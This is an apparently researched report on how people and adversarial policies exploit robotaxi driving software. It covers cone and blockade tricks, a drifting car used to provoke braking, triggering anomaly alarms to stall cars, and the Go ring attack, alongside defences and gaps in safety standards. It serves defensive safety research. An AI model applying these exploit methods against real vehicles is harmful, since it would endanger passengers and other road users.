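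According to SFist, Waymo's cars now drive somewhat more assertively than when they first appeared in San Francisco, though they remain very cautious near pedestrians at crossings. More assertive driving may discourage people from pushing in at junctions, but it does little about someone already standing beside a stationary car.

### When there was still a driver on board

People were hostile to Waymo's cars before the company removed the drivers. Jalopnik's *The Good People Of Phoenix Are Egging The Self-Driving Google Cars* (2021) draws on police reports from two Arizona cities. One man threw eggs at several Waymos from a black car. Another, standing in a cycle lane, swore at an employee behind the wheel of a Waymo and broke its mirror. In a third incident, a Waymo turned sharply left and cut off two motorcyclists. One of them approached the car shouting, and the Waymo employee had to get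 away.

That last employee did what nobody could do for Fulop. While Waymo kept backup drivers in its cars, an angry person could damage a car but would have had trouble holding it in place, because the simplest remedy was for the driver to take over. Once the drivers were gone, people could trap passengers by exploiting the software's caution around pedestrians, which had previously been a minor inconvenience.

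Most people who take advantage of cautious cars only want to save a few seconds, as did the human drivers who "bullied" automated cars at stop signs in reports that Wan and colleagues cite. Soni and Fox's experiment offers a little controlled evidence about why people do it, since the three volunteers who forced emergency stops were counting on the safety passenger.

It is much less certain that the public is learning to exploit robotaxis more over time. News reports have increased partly because there are more robotaxis, and an egging in Denver now gets attention that an earlier one in Arizona did not. Waymo could find out by comparing, each year, how often other drivers cut in front of its robotaxis and in front of similar cars with human drivers on the same streets. A widening gap would be good evidence that people had learned to exploit the robotaxis.

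### A patrol car that swerves on purpose

On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol ran a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow down across the lanes, often weaving, and other vehicles stay behind them. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a driverless Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo dropped back into line.

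Video of the encounter drew more than 3.3 million views, but it is poor evidence of how fast the Waymo was going. Richman notes in *San Francisco Waymo Tries to Pass CHP Cars Holding Back Freeway Traffic* that one repost was labeled as sped up. The Highway Patrol confirmed that the car stayed behind the traffic break, contrary to Jalopnik's headline, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*. But Jalopnik's article reports that the patrol cars blocked the Waymo and that workers were standing on the road ahead.

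The officers had no contact with Waymo and controlled its car only by how they drove, as an adversary would. A patrol car weaving across lanes and the drifting car on the motorway both move in ways that have little to do with where they are going, but the robotaxi should obey the patrol car and ignore the drifting one. Training it to discount nearby cars that weave or swerve for no apparent reason would probably make it harder to fool, but would also make it more likely to drive past a traffic break towards the workers.

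A rough calculation shows how much distrust is reasonable. Say that obeying a fake signal costs 1 unit of delay, ignoring a real one costs K units, and the car believes with probability q that the signal is fake. Ignoring it is better only if

q × 1 > (1 − q) × K, or q > K/(K + 1).

If driving into a work zone is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should ignore a signal to stop only when it is more than 99.9% sure that nobody with authority is giving it. The ratio is lower on a motorway, where a needless slowdown can also cause a crash, but the car should still give way in response to most odd behaviour on city streets.

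Flashing lights and police markings would help the car recognise an officer, but cones carry no proof of who put them there. Waymo's cars have been both too cautious and not cautious enough around genuine cones. One got stuck among cones and lane closures on Denver's Colfax Avenue in August 2026, according to Westword. A few months earlier, another drove a passenger through a construction zone on Highway 101. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "went through the cones and then sped up". Waymo issued a recall in June after several of its vehicles drove into freeway construction zones. Making the cars less cautious around cones would have helped the one in Denver but made the freeway problem worse.

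Nobody was hurt in the traffic break, but California's motor-vehicle department ordered Waymo to suspend all freeway service. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, attributes the order to this incident, though earlier trouble in construction zones may have contributed. A regulator would probably be less severe about a robotaxi that waits too long behind a cone, so companies have another reason to err on the side of stopping.

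### No confirmed crash so far

In all these cases, the exploit left a car standing still. People found the methods by hand, used them in full view and needed only their own bodies, a car or a few cones. These cases confirm that deployed robotaxis can be exploited because they are too cautious, and that people will do this repeatedly. They provide very little evidence about whether a trained adversary could make a robotaxi crash.

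As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone causing a robotaxi to crash by a deliberately misleading manoeuvre, or of a staged insurance crash that exploited a robotaxi's driving. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, relaying The New York Times, mentions more direct aggression by people who tried to run Waymos off the road.

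Waymo has also sued a Tesla driver over an alleged deliberate crash in March 2024. Waymo says he drove through a stop sign, hit one of its cars and then hit it again (Leigh, 2024, *If You Choose To Trash A Robotaxi, Waymo Won’t Hesitate To Sue*). The driver says the Waymo caused the crash. If Waymo's account is right, he rammed the car, and the crash reveals no weakness in its driving policy.

Fraudsters who stage crashes have a practical reason to avoid robotaxis, because the scheme depends on the victim being unable to prove what happened, and a robotaxi records its surroundings from many angles. The recording would be less useful against a subtle attack, because it would show a car drifting within its lane, which is legal and common among careless drivers.

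### What a crash report leaves out

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at the time of impact or in the 30 seconds before it. On the form, companies report the time and place, the road and weather, the kind of road user or object involved, how each party was moving beforehand, where they made contact, and how badly anyone was hurt. The form ends with a written account, part of which the company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential, but it has no field for recording whether somebody acted on purpose.

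For this purpose, a crash requires a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A robotaxi stuck behind cones for twenty minutes doesn't count, and neither does one whose passengers are waiting for a man to go away. Figures from Denver show how many incidents are missing from public records. Waymo logged about 30 incidents there and reported seven to the police, but prosecutors had charged nobody, so a count of criminal cases would have included none of them.

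After an impact, the company knows how everyone moved but can only guess why. Intent tends to appear, if at all, as a remark in the written account. For example, Waymo (2024) told the state of California in a report about a July 2024 incident that a cyclist reached out and touched a stationary Waymo, backed up slightly, dropped the bicycle and fell to the ground. The company wrote that the contact may have been intentional and that it was unclear whether the car and the bicycle had touched at all. It filed the report partly because a news story had mentioned an alleged crash. This is only Waymo's description, and the cyclist received medical attention. Somebody sorting such reports by category would see only a possible collision with a cyclist.

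The motorway example would leave even less trace. If the robotaxi brakes for the drifting car and the lorry hits the robotaxi from behind, the form would list the crash as a rear-end collision between a slowing car and a lorry. The drifting car may be missing from the written account because it touched nothing. Griffith cites a 2023 study in which self-driving cars were twice as likely as human drivers to be in rear-end collisions, though Waymo disputes this with its own data. Even if the study is right, ordinary over-caution, rather than attacks, could explain the difference.

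The lack of a confirmed case is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody is causing spectacular crashes this way, but weak evidence about subtle ones. Companies can look for cases much more easily than outsiders can. They could search their recordings for cars that are repeatedly nearby when a robotaxi brakes hard needlessly, much as Waymo's investigator connected about 30 blockades to one man in a Corolla.

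## How well the tested defences work

A robotaxi company that finds a repeated trick in its recordings can train its driving policy against that trick. To know whether the defence is any good, the company then needs three measurements. Write π_d for the defended policy, σ_old for the attack that prompted the defence, σ_new for the best attack that a fresh search finds against π_d, and σ_0 for ordinary traffic. With C as the harm or delay that results, the measurements are

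C(σ_old, π_d), C(σ_new, π_d) and C(σ_0, π_d).

A competent fresh search should do at least as well as the old attack, because the search can start from that attack. The first number is therefore the least harm the company should expect from a determined attacker. Since a car that never moved would resist most collision attacks, the third number has to include needless stops as well as crashes.

The runner that Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned against one adversary did well on the first measurement and badly on the other two. Most later tests of driving policies omit the second measurement.

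### Retraining beside the attacker

Sharif and Marijan retrained their two simulated victims at the T-junction for 306 more episodes, half as many as in the original training. They did this separately against the collision-seeking attacker and the off-road attacker, neither of which changed during the retraining. The table gives error rates on a scale from 0 to 1, with a slash separating the two victims' rates.

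| Error by the victims | Collision-seeking attacker, before | After | Off-road attacker, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting another car | 0.19 / 0.10 | 0.26 / 0.39 | 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.08 / 0.07 |
| Hitting another object | 0 / 0.15 | 0 / 0.19 | 0.65 / 0.28 | 0 / 0.06 |
| Steering off the road or out of lane | 0.16 / 0.38 | 0.04 / 0.21 | 0.91 / 0.97 | 0.04 / 0.17 |

Retraining victims against the off-road attacker worked well against that attacker. But victims retrained against the collision-seeking attacker hit other cars more often than before when they faced it again. Sharif and Marijan think the victims learned little from this training because they could seldom recover from a deliberate collision. This seems plausible, and it is a reason to train against attacks that victims can recover from.

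Retraining lowered the error rates but barely changed the time to the first collision, which still came after about 15 seconds with the off-road attacker present. The rates fell because the retrained cars recovered after that collision and drove on safely.

Some of the improvement may not be due to the attacker. After retraining, the victims left their lane less often with the off-road attacker present (0.04 and 0.17) than they originally had with no attacker (0.09 and 0.28). They had been undertrained, and another 306 episodes of ordinary driving might have improved them about as much. Retraining a third pair of victims without an attacker would have shown how much of the improvement came from the attacker. Sharif and Marijan report no test of the retrained cars in ordinary traffic, and they leave retraining the attacker to future work.

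Some newer methods also use hostile traffic. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites two, ADV-0 and AWM, which adapt a driving policy to simulated cars trained to expose its failures. These are the right kind of opponents for a defence against adversarial behaviour, but the finished policy would still have to be tested against new ones.

### Retraining against altered inputs

Reported results are much better for two recent methods, but these were tested against an attacker who changes the numbers inside the victim's computer. Overlapping teams developed both methods and tested them on the same simulated task, a left turn across oncoming traffic. The victim observes its own speed and heading and the movements of its six nearest neighbours, and it chooses only its acceleration.

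Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that earlier attackers had the wrong goal. An attacker rewarded for lowering the victim's total reward may settle for making the ride slow or uncomfortable. Theirs earns a reward only for a collision, and it plans a sequence of small changes whose effects add up. The victim trains against it under two constraints. One keeps the victim away from actions that the attacker's own estimates rate as likely to end in a crash. The other keeps its action on altered data close to its action on accurate data:

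E[ (π(o) − π(o′))² ] ≤ ε,

where o is the accurate observation, o′ is the altered one, and ε is a small tolerance.

With no attack, the defended policy completed every turn and averaged 12.6 m/s, slightly slower than the 13.1 m/s of the fastest undefended policy. Under attack, it completed 96%, 74.5% and 87.2% of turns as the permitted changes grew larger. A policy trained with PPO, a standard method without a defence, completed 41.3%, 3.5% and 1%.

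The rise from 74.5% to 87.2% is suspicious. An attacker allowed to make large changes can also make small ones, so raising the limit cannot weaken the best possible attack. Unless the researchers trained a separate policy for each limit, the attacker at the highest limit missed a better attack, and the policy would do worse than 87.2% against an attacker that found it.

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, limited the attacker to a few moments in each turn. They reasoned that accidents depend on a few critical moments, and that a victim under constant attack never learns what normal driving looks like. Their method, CARRL, stores attacked and normal moments separately so that training includes enough of both. The trained victim completed 100% of turns without an attack, and 96.3%, 95.6% and 61.3% as the attacker's changes grew larger.

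CARRL's defence also slowed the car. Its policy averaged 11.0 m/s in clean traffic, compared with 13.0 for PPO, which also completed every turn. In another test, where the attacker could alter the data at every step, CARRL had substantially fewer collisions than a version trained against constant attack, but it completed slightly fewer turns. More of its attempts must therefore have ended with the car neither crashing nor completing the turn. This result is better against an attacker who wants to cause a crash, but worse against one who wants to stall the car.

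Both teams calculated the altered data using the victim's current policy, so the attack adapted to the defence to some extent. It is unclear whether either team also trained a new attacker from scratch against the victim's finished policy.

Neither result provides much evidence about the car that drifts towards its lane line. The constraint on π(o) and π(o′) relies on an accurate observation to return to, but when the neighbouring car really does drift, the observation is already accurate. To use the same idea, developers would have to decide which real movements should not change how the self-driving car drives, and a slight drift is sometimes the start of a lane change.

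### Self-play with more kinds of driver

Developers can also try to leave fewer weaknesses for an attacker to find by training the policy among a wide range of drivers. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) presented Gigaflow, a system that trained a policy through self-play over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without human driving data. The same policy controlled every car, but each car had its own mixture of rewards, so some drove cautiously and others assertively.

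*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that in a long self-play test, Gigaflow's cars drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which they hit something or left the road. That is impressive for ordinary driving, but all the cars in the test ran the same policy, and none was trying to make another fail.

Sisask and colleagues trained smaller models in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them. The penalty for a collision varied between cars, from almost nothing to a maximum. The 10% of cars with the lowest penalties were involved in 49% of collisions between vehicles. If collisions were unrelated to the penalty, the expected share would be 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The other car's penalty made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that one driver has limited ability to prevent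 a collision alone. If they are right, making the victim more cautious gives limited protection against a driver who doesn't care about collisions.

Their policies also relied too heavily on other drivers' cooperation. In the CARLA simulator, among cars running a different program, the tested car got stuck in 17% of scenarios. In one typical case, it pulled out to pass a vehicle, met an oncoming car, and both stopped for good. In self-play, the oncoming car would presumably have made room. An adversary could produce the same deadlock by refusing to move.

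These models had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and scored far lower in CARLA, so Gigaflow may not share the problem. But more training does not necessarily remove it. Wei, Wu and colleagues started from a policy trained on 100 billion self-play transitions. Each transition is a tenth of a second of one car's experience, so the total is about 317 years of driving. They tested the policy in 1,000 difficult traffic situations, repeating each with eight kinds of surrounding traffic. It reached its goal safely in 68.4% of runs and caused a collision in only 3.8%. In 23.1% it ran out of time, mostly because it kept yielding or became deadlocked.

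Ordinary self-play may be poor at correcting this because the policy keeps making the same choice and gets no data on what a bolder one would have achieved. CounterPlay restarts several seconds before the failure and tries five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. It accepts a retry only if the car reaches its goal without causing another vehicle to crash or leave the road, or to do so sooner than it otherwise would have. The retry must then succeed again with fresh random choices before the policy learns from it.

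| Result after 1 billion more transitions, difficult situations | Ordinary self-play | CounterPlay |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier timeouts now completed safely | 4.9% | 45.9% |
| Earlier successes still completed safely | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Runs with a collision that was the car's fault | 2.2% | 2.6% |

CounterPlay is the best evidence so far that developers can reduce over-caution without making a car reckless. When Wei, Wu and colleagues set the original policy to drive aggressively, its benchmark score rose from 58.5 to 69.9, but its at-fault collision rate also rose, from 3.8% to 4.4%. With CounterPlay and a driving style halfway between normal and aggressive, the score was 73.6 and the collision rate was 1.8%.

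The improvement might not hold up against a hostile driver. CounterPlay rejects a retry if another vehicle crashes, but not if that vehicle only has to brake. Some of the bolder choices may therefore work because other drivers give way, which an adversary might not do. The tests used eight kinds of traffic, all fixed in advance, and none had learned to exploit the policy.

The same experiments cast some doubt on training against a varied pool of opponents, a remedy that Gleave and colleagues considered promising. When Wei, Wu and colleagues had earlier versions of the policy drive some of the cars during the extra training, the score rose only from 58.5 to 58.7. Earlier versions of one policy probably share most of its habits, so this result is evidence against that particular pool more than against varied opponents in general.

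### Rewarding cars for confusing their neighbours

Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, built something closer to an adversary into self-play. In each episode, half the cars are "probing" cars, which earn a reward for making their neighbours uncertain. To measure a car's uncertainty, the researchers run its network five times with different random parts switched off and compare the outputs. If U_j(t) is the uncertainty of neighbour j at time t, a probing car earns its normal driving reward plus

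(1/3) Σ [ U_j(t) − U_j(t − 1) ],

summed over its three nearest neighbours. Because the reward depends on the change in uncertainty, a probing car gains nothing by moving next to a car that is already confused. It has to cause new confusion, and as the other cars learn to cope, it has to find another way.

The researchers then tested the policy with every car back in its normal role. On nuPlan Val14, a set of recorded traffic scenes that the policy had not trained on, it scored 99.12%, compared with 97.97% for ordinary self-play. On Argoverse 2, which was also new to the policy, it scored 82.39% against 78.03%. On Waymo's recorded scenes, the source of the training data, the scores were nearly equal (99.41% against 99.29%), and the policy's collision rate was slightly higher (2.25% against 1.92%).

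The 99.12% score shouldn't be read as a rate of safe driving. It is meant to be the share of runs in which the car reaches its goal without a collision, but the collision rate on nuPlan was 9.53%, which would limit such a score to 90.47%. The two figures must therefore have different bases. The comparison with ordinary self-play may still be fair, since both policies went through the same evaluation, but their collision rates on nuPlan hardly differed (9.53% against 9.61%).

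It is also uncertain how closely a probing car resembles an attacker. It gets no direct reward for causing a crash or a needless stop, and it would get no reward at all when the policy is confidently wrong. For example, the robotaxi that brakes for a drifting car may be quite sure that the car will change lanes. But a probing car searches for unfamiliar situations, and Lim and Soh's results suggest that many successful attacks begin there.

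Self-play has also been used to train end-to-end models. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) first trains a small policy on exact positions, much as Gigaflow did. It then trains a larger policy to imitate the small one using only simple computer-drawn images of boxes and lines, and finally adapts the image-processing part to real photographs. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the resulting model scored an average of 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same kind of model trained on human driving. The gain came mainly from scenes of medium difficulty (51.9 against 34.6), and the self-play model did worse in the most extreme scenes (21.6 against 32.5). Because the larger policy imitates the smaller one, it may also inherit any habit that an adversary could exploit.

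Nobody appears to have published a test that trains an adversary against a frozen copy of one of these self-play policies, including Gigaflow's. The existing results show a good deal about how the policies drive in unfamiliar traffic, but almost nothing about how well they resist attack. Marvi and colleagues could run such a test fairly easily, because they already have cars that can unsettle their neighbours. They could freeze the finished policy, train a new probing car against it, and count the avoidable stops and crashes.

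### The longer record in Go

Researchers have run that experiment repeatedly in the board game Go. KataGo is an open-source program that plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against a frozen copy of it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, reports that these adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The adversary did not play Go well. In its most successful line of play, it led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring, which KataGo failed to defend. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

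In 2024, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own remedy, extra training on hand-built positions like those the attack creates. The second alternated between training the program against an adversary and training a new adversary against the program. The third replaced the program's network with a transformer, a different design that might not share the flaw. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but new adversaries won 91% of games against the first defence, 81% against the second and 78% against the third, mostly with new variations on the ring attack.

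The second result is the most worrying for driving, because a careful developer would probably try repeated rounds. The program had trained against many versions of the ring attack and still had not learned to defend against it in general. Testing it only against the adversaries from its training would have made the defence look much better than it was.

The comparison with driving is imperfect, because some differences favour the defender in Go and others favour the attacker. Go is a zero-sum game with exact observations and fixed rules, which should make it easier to defend. But an attacker can play millions of games against a downloaded copy of KataGo and lose only time, whereas a robotaxi's software is private and a failed attempt on the road may end in injury or arrest. An adversary in Go can also place a stone on almost any free point, while physics limits how a car can move. Finally,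 KataGo has to keep playing, while a robotaxi can slow down when it is uncertain, which prevents many crashes but doesn't help against an attacker who wants it to stop.

### Alarms and fallback controllers

Companies can also protect the driving policy while the car is on the road, for example with an anomaly detector that flags unusual inputs or unusual activity inside the network. Marvi and colleagues' uncertainty measure could serve as one. In the tenth of cases with the highest uncertainty, their policy crashed, left the road or failed to finish 15% of the time, compared with 1% in the tenth with the lowest.

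Suppose the car switched to a more careful mode in the tenth of situations where its policy was most uncertain. By a rough calculation from the overall failure rates, it would switch in at least two-fifths of the situations where the policy would fail. But 85% of the switches would happen in situations the policy would have handled successfully. These figures are for ordinary traffic, and an attack that left the policy confident would not trigger the switch.

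False alarms are a greater problem when attacks are rare. Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported that their detector caught 88% of adversarial paths and flagged 27% of normal ones. At those rates, if one path in 10,000 were adversarial, only about one alarm in 3,000 would be genuine.

Who benefits from a detector depends on what the car does after an alarm. A fallback controller, a simpler program that takes over when the main policy seems unreliable, usually slows the car, keeps it in its lane or stops it. If a detector catches in time 90 of 100 attacks that would each have caused a crash, and the fallback stops the car safely each time, ten crashes remain and the other 90 become delays. This is a large gain against an attacker who wants a crash.

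If an alarm makes the car stop, an attacker who wants a stop can set off the alarm instead of fooling the driving policy. In simulation, the probing cars learned to raise their neighbours' uncertainty, which is the signal the alarm would use. A sudden halt on a motorway would also be dangerous. A fallback for this case would have to keep the car moving, perhaps at a lower speed, as long as an independent check showed that the way was clear. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would not require this.

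### Remote staff and software updates

A remote employee can sometimes recognise a prank that the software mistakes for roadworks. When nothing blocks the car, as with boxes beside an empty lane, the employee could look through the cameras, approve a path and end the delay within about a minute. Remote help is much less effective when an attacker stays close to the car, as during the attack on Doug Fulop's Waymo.

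Attackers can also create a queue by stopping cars faster than remote staff can release them. Putting down a cone takes seconds, but if each stalled car takes five minutes to deal with, one employee can clear only 12 an hour. A company that relies on remote help therefore needs enough staff for a coordinated protest, not just for an average day. Remote staff are also too slow to help with the drifting car, because the robotaxi brakes long before anyone can look at the screen.

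Software updates take days, as Waymo's correction did after the towed-pickup collisions. An update can reach every car in the fleet, and it changes the fixed policy that an attacker has been studying. But an attack may still work after a small change. Some of Lim and Soh's adversaries worked on robots they had not trained against, and the Go programs lost to variations of an attack that the programs' developers had specifically addressed.

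An update is most useful when the car's response was clearly wrong, as when the planner treated an empty lane as blocked. An update for cones is harder to write because the cones may be genuine. It would have to enable the car to tell real roadworks from fake ones, or to pass both slowly and safely.

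## What safety assurance would need to cover

Each time a robotaxi company updates its driving software, it has to decide whether the new version is safe enough to carry passengers. The most obvious evidence is how far its cars have driven without a serious failure. If failures happen at random at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of a clean record over n miles is e^(−λn). The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is

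λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If a fleet drives 10 million miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 failures per 10 million miles. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so it could collect that much evidence on a new version in two and a half weeks.

The bound holds only while the cars keep meeting the same mix of situations. Let w be the number of times per mile that a car meets a particular situation, and r the chance that it fails when it does. The overall rate is a sum over all situations:

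λ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

A clean driving record limits how high a car's overall failure rate can be, but a situation in which the car nearly always fails adds almost nothing to that rate if the car hardly ever meets it. An attacker looks for such a situation and then makes it common.

Suppose that in those 10 million miles the fleet met 20 drivers who deliberately drifted towards a robotaxi, and it handled all of them well. The 95% upper bound on its chance of failing with such a driver is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. With only five such drivers the bound would be 45%, and with none the record would set no limit. If a video then made drifting as common as the blockades in Denver, at roughly 36 per million miles, the fleet would meet 360 such drivers in its next 10 million miles. With a 14% chance of failure, it would fail about 50 times, although its clean record had seemed to rule out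 more than three failures over that distance.

Even the 14% figure holds only if later attackers are no better than the first 20. Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues warn in *Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries* (2025) that one person could find a manoeuvre that makes the victim crash and leaves the attacker unharmed. People around the world could then use it against every car with the same weakness. Simulated miles have the same limitation as real ones if the simulated drivers behave like ordinary drivers.

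### Where safety work ends and cybersecurity begins

The carmakers' standards sort hazards by cause. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) covers cars that do something dangerous although no part has broken, and it lists unexpected behaviour by decision-making algorithms as one example. A robotaxi that brakes hard for a car drifting within its own lane fits that description well.

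ISO 21448 also covers the effects of other road users, and reasonably foreseeable misuse "by the user or by other road participants". This is the clearest coverage of adversarial road users in the established safety and cybersecurity standards described here. A company could hardly claim that such misuse was unforeseeable after a widely seen video of the cone trick and about 30 blockades by one man in Denver.

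Coverage is less certain because ISO excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse, its term for "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". The withdrawn first edition (ISO, 2019) used that term for intentional alterations to how the system operates. A drifting driver alters nothing in the robotaxi, so the older exclusion would not have applied. A company could read the newer one as excluding anyone who tries to stop a robotaxi. That reading seems strained, because a person in another car isn't using the system. ISO lists the standard as due for revision, so its committee could settle the point.

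Even if the standard covers the drifting car, a company could follow it without testing against an attacker. The standard suggests long-term road tests, test tracks, simulation and deliberately introducing conditions that might trigger a hazard, but none of these has to include an opponent that adapts to the car.

For attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities, ISO refers developers to another standard, ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), which covers risks to electrical and electronic systems, their components and their interfaces. The corresponding law in many countries is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It lets authorities approve a new type of vehicle only if the manufacturer manages cybersecurity properly, and it defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components".

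An annex to Regulation 155 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. Threats 1 to 29 range from dishonest staff to infected USB sticks, and none of them concerns how another road user drives. The list includes false radio messages between vehicles, such as those for coordinating manoeuvres. It therefore covers a driver who falsely announces a lane change by radio but not one who fakes it by drifting, even if the robotaxi brakes just as hard for both.

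| What the other person does | ISO 21448 (safety) | UN Regulation 155 (cybersecurity) |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks into the car's computer | Outside its scope | Covered |
| Sends false radio messages about a manoeuvre | Attack itself outside its scope | Covered by name |
| Interferes with a sensor | Outside its scope if this is a cyber threat | Probably covered |
| Puts a cone on the bonnet | Probably covered as foreseeable misuse | No matching entry among threats 1 to 29 |
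| Drifts within the next lane | Probably covered as foreseeable misuse or an effect of other road users | No matching entry among threats 1 to 29 |

Regulation 155 also requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk", and it defines a threat broadly as a potential cause of an incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. An authority could use this wording to ask about hostile driving. But the manufacturer could reasonably reply that a drifting car threatens no electronic component. If its safety engineers also assumed that deliberate attacks were the cybersecurity team's responsibility, as they might, neither group would test for hostile driving.

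Several other standards cover parts of the problem. IEEE 2846 covers the assumptions that driving software makes about other road users. A list of reasonable assumptions is also useful to an attacker, who can try to violate each one. UL 4600 covers the contents of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of automated driving systems.

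### The new rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted the first ones for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules exist under two international agreements, as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, according to the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation 185 sets out how authorities approve vehicles with automated driving systems, and it covers most classes of passenger and goods vehicle, including small four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

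The new rules require a manufacturer to present a safety case, have an audited system for managing safety over the vehicle's whole life, and meet strict criteria for the credibility of its test environments, including simulators (UN News, 2026). The January 2026 draft required automated systems to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets almost the same benchmark.

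This benchmark is close to the reference driver in the test for avoidable failure, so a regulator could use it to judge the drifting-car case. It is unclear how strictly regulators will apply it. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, calls the rules performance-based, whereas Sidley (2026), in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, stresses that the draft relied on safety assurance instead of explicit performance metrics. Both descriptions can be right if the rules set the goal and leave manufacturers to argue that they have met it. A manufacturer might then argue only that its car is safe in traffic where nobody is hostile.

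The guidance for the new rules could close that gap, but the proposals so far focus on other problems. One proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes two classes of road user that a safety case should address: those who use the road intentionally and know the traffic rules, and those, including children and animals, who cannot be expected to respond predictably to signals or rules. An adversary technically belongs to the first class, but uses knowledge of the rules to make the car fail. A safety case that treats everyone in that class as cooperative would therefore not cover adversaries.

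The draft regulation also has a requirement about unreasonable disruption to traffic, which might apply to a robotaxi that stays behind cones long after a human driver would have left. In April 2026 the UK proposed clearer guidance on this requirement, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under the proposal, a vehicle may slow for traffic lights or wait at a turn, even if others have to adjust their speed. The proposal doesn't specify how long a vehicle may stand still when someone is deliberately keeping it stopped. The requirement protects the surrounding traffic more directly than the passenger inside.

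There is still time to add hostile road users to the guidance. The responsible working party asked for the draft to go to the UN forum in November 2026 for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The group that drafted the rules has also requested authority to prepare amendments.

The EU's existing type-approval rules for automated driving systems, published on EUR-Lex, call for documents demonstrating that a system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users "in the relevant scenarios". Whether those documents must cover attacks depends largely on whether authorities count an attack as a relevant scenario.

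The UN vote does not by itself create binding law in the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each participating country then begins its own process and may report that it cannot adopt the rules. Regulators can still intervene after an incident, as California did when it suspended Waymo's freeway service, but by then the weakness has already appeared in traffic.

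### Whether developers already test for this

Celik and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, developers run many simulated tests but "are not testing for malicious physical interactions from attackers", such as cones on a bonnet or hostile manoeuvres. The US Department of Transportation funded the project. Celik is also an author of the Acero study, whose team had sent a technical report to 11 companies.

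Their statement suggests that such testing is not widely known among specialists, but it is weak evidence that no company does it. A developer has good reason to keep the results private, since a list of successful attacks would help attackers. Waymo corrected its software within days of the towed-pickup collisions, which shows that it can respond to a failure, but not whether it also searches for failures that a hostile driver could cause. An outside auditor could find out quickly by asking for the date, method and results of the latest such search.

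### What the safety case has to contain

A safety case that includes adversaries has to start by describing the attacker, because no car can resist every attacker. Song and colleagues do this well. They limit how their attacker may drive, and they state that the attacker knows the victim's control software, can measure the victim's speed and relative position, and searches for manoeuvres in a simulator. They acknowledge that the driving limits make their threat model narrow, and their program lets users remove those limits.

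A robotaxi company would need to describe at least two kinds of attacker. The first can do whatever people already do on the street, using their own body, a car and a few cones. The second has a copy of the software, unlimited simulated attempts and a car that a computer can steer precisely. For each, the company should state how many people or vehicles take part, what the attackers know and which risks they accept. It can then make a stronger promise about the first attacker than about the second, and readers can see which attacks the promise leaves out.

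To apply the test for avoidable failure, the company must set the reference driver's reaction time and caution before it sees the results. Otherwise it could adjust them afterward to make any crash look unavoidable.

The search for attacks must adapt to the current software, because a defence can stop an old attack and fail against a new one, as happened with the retrained robots and Go programs. It should also look for more than the single most damaging manoeuvre, because a developer who repairs only the worst weakness may leave the second worst untouched. Celik and colleagues use generative flow networks, a kind of model that learns to produce a variety of high-scoring answers, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one. The method has difficulty when nearly all manoeuvres fail and so earn no reward, a problem the researchers worked on at length.

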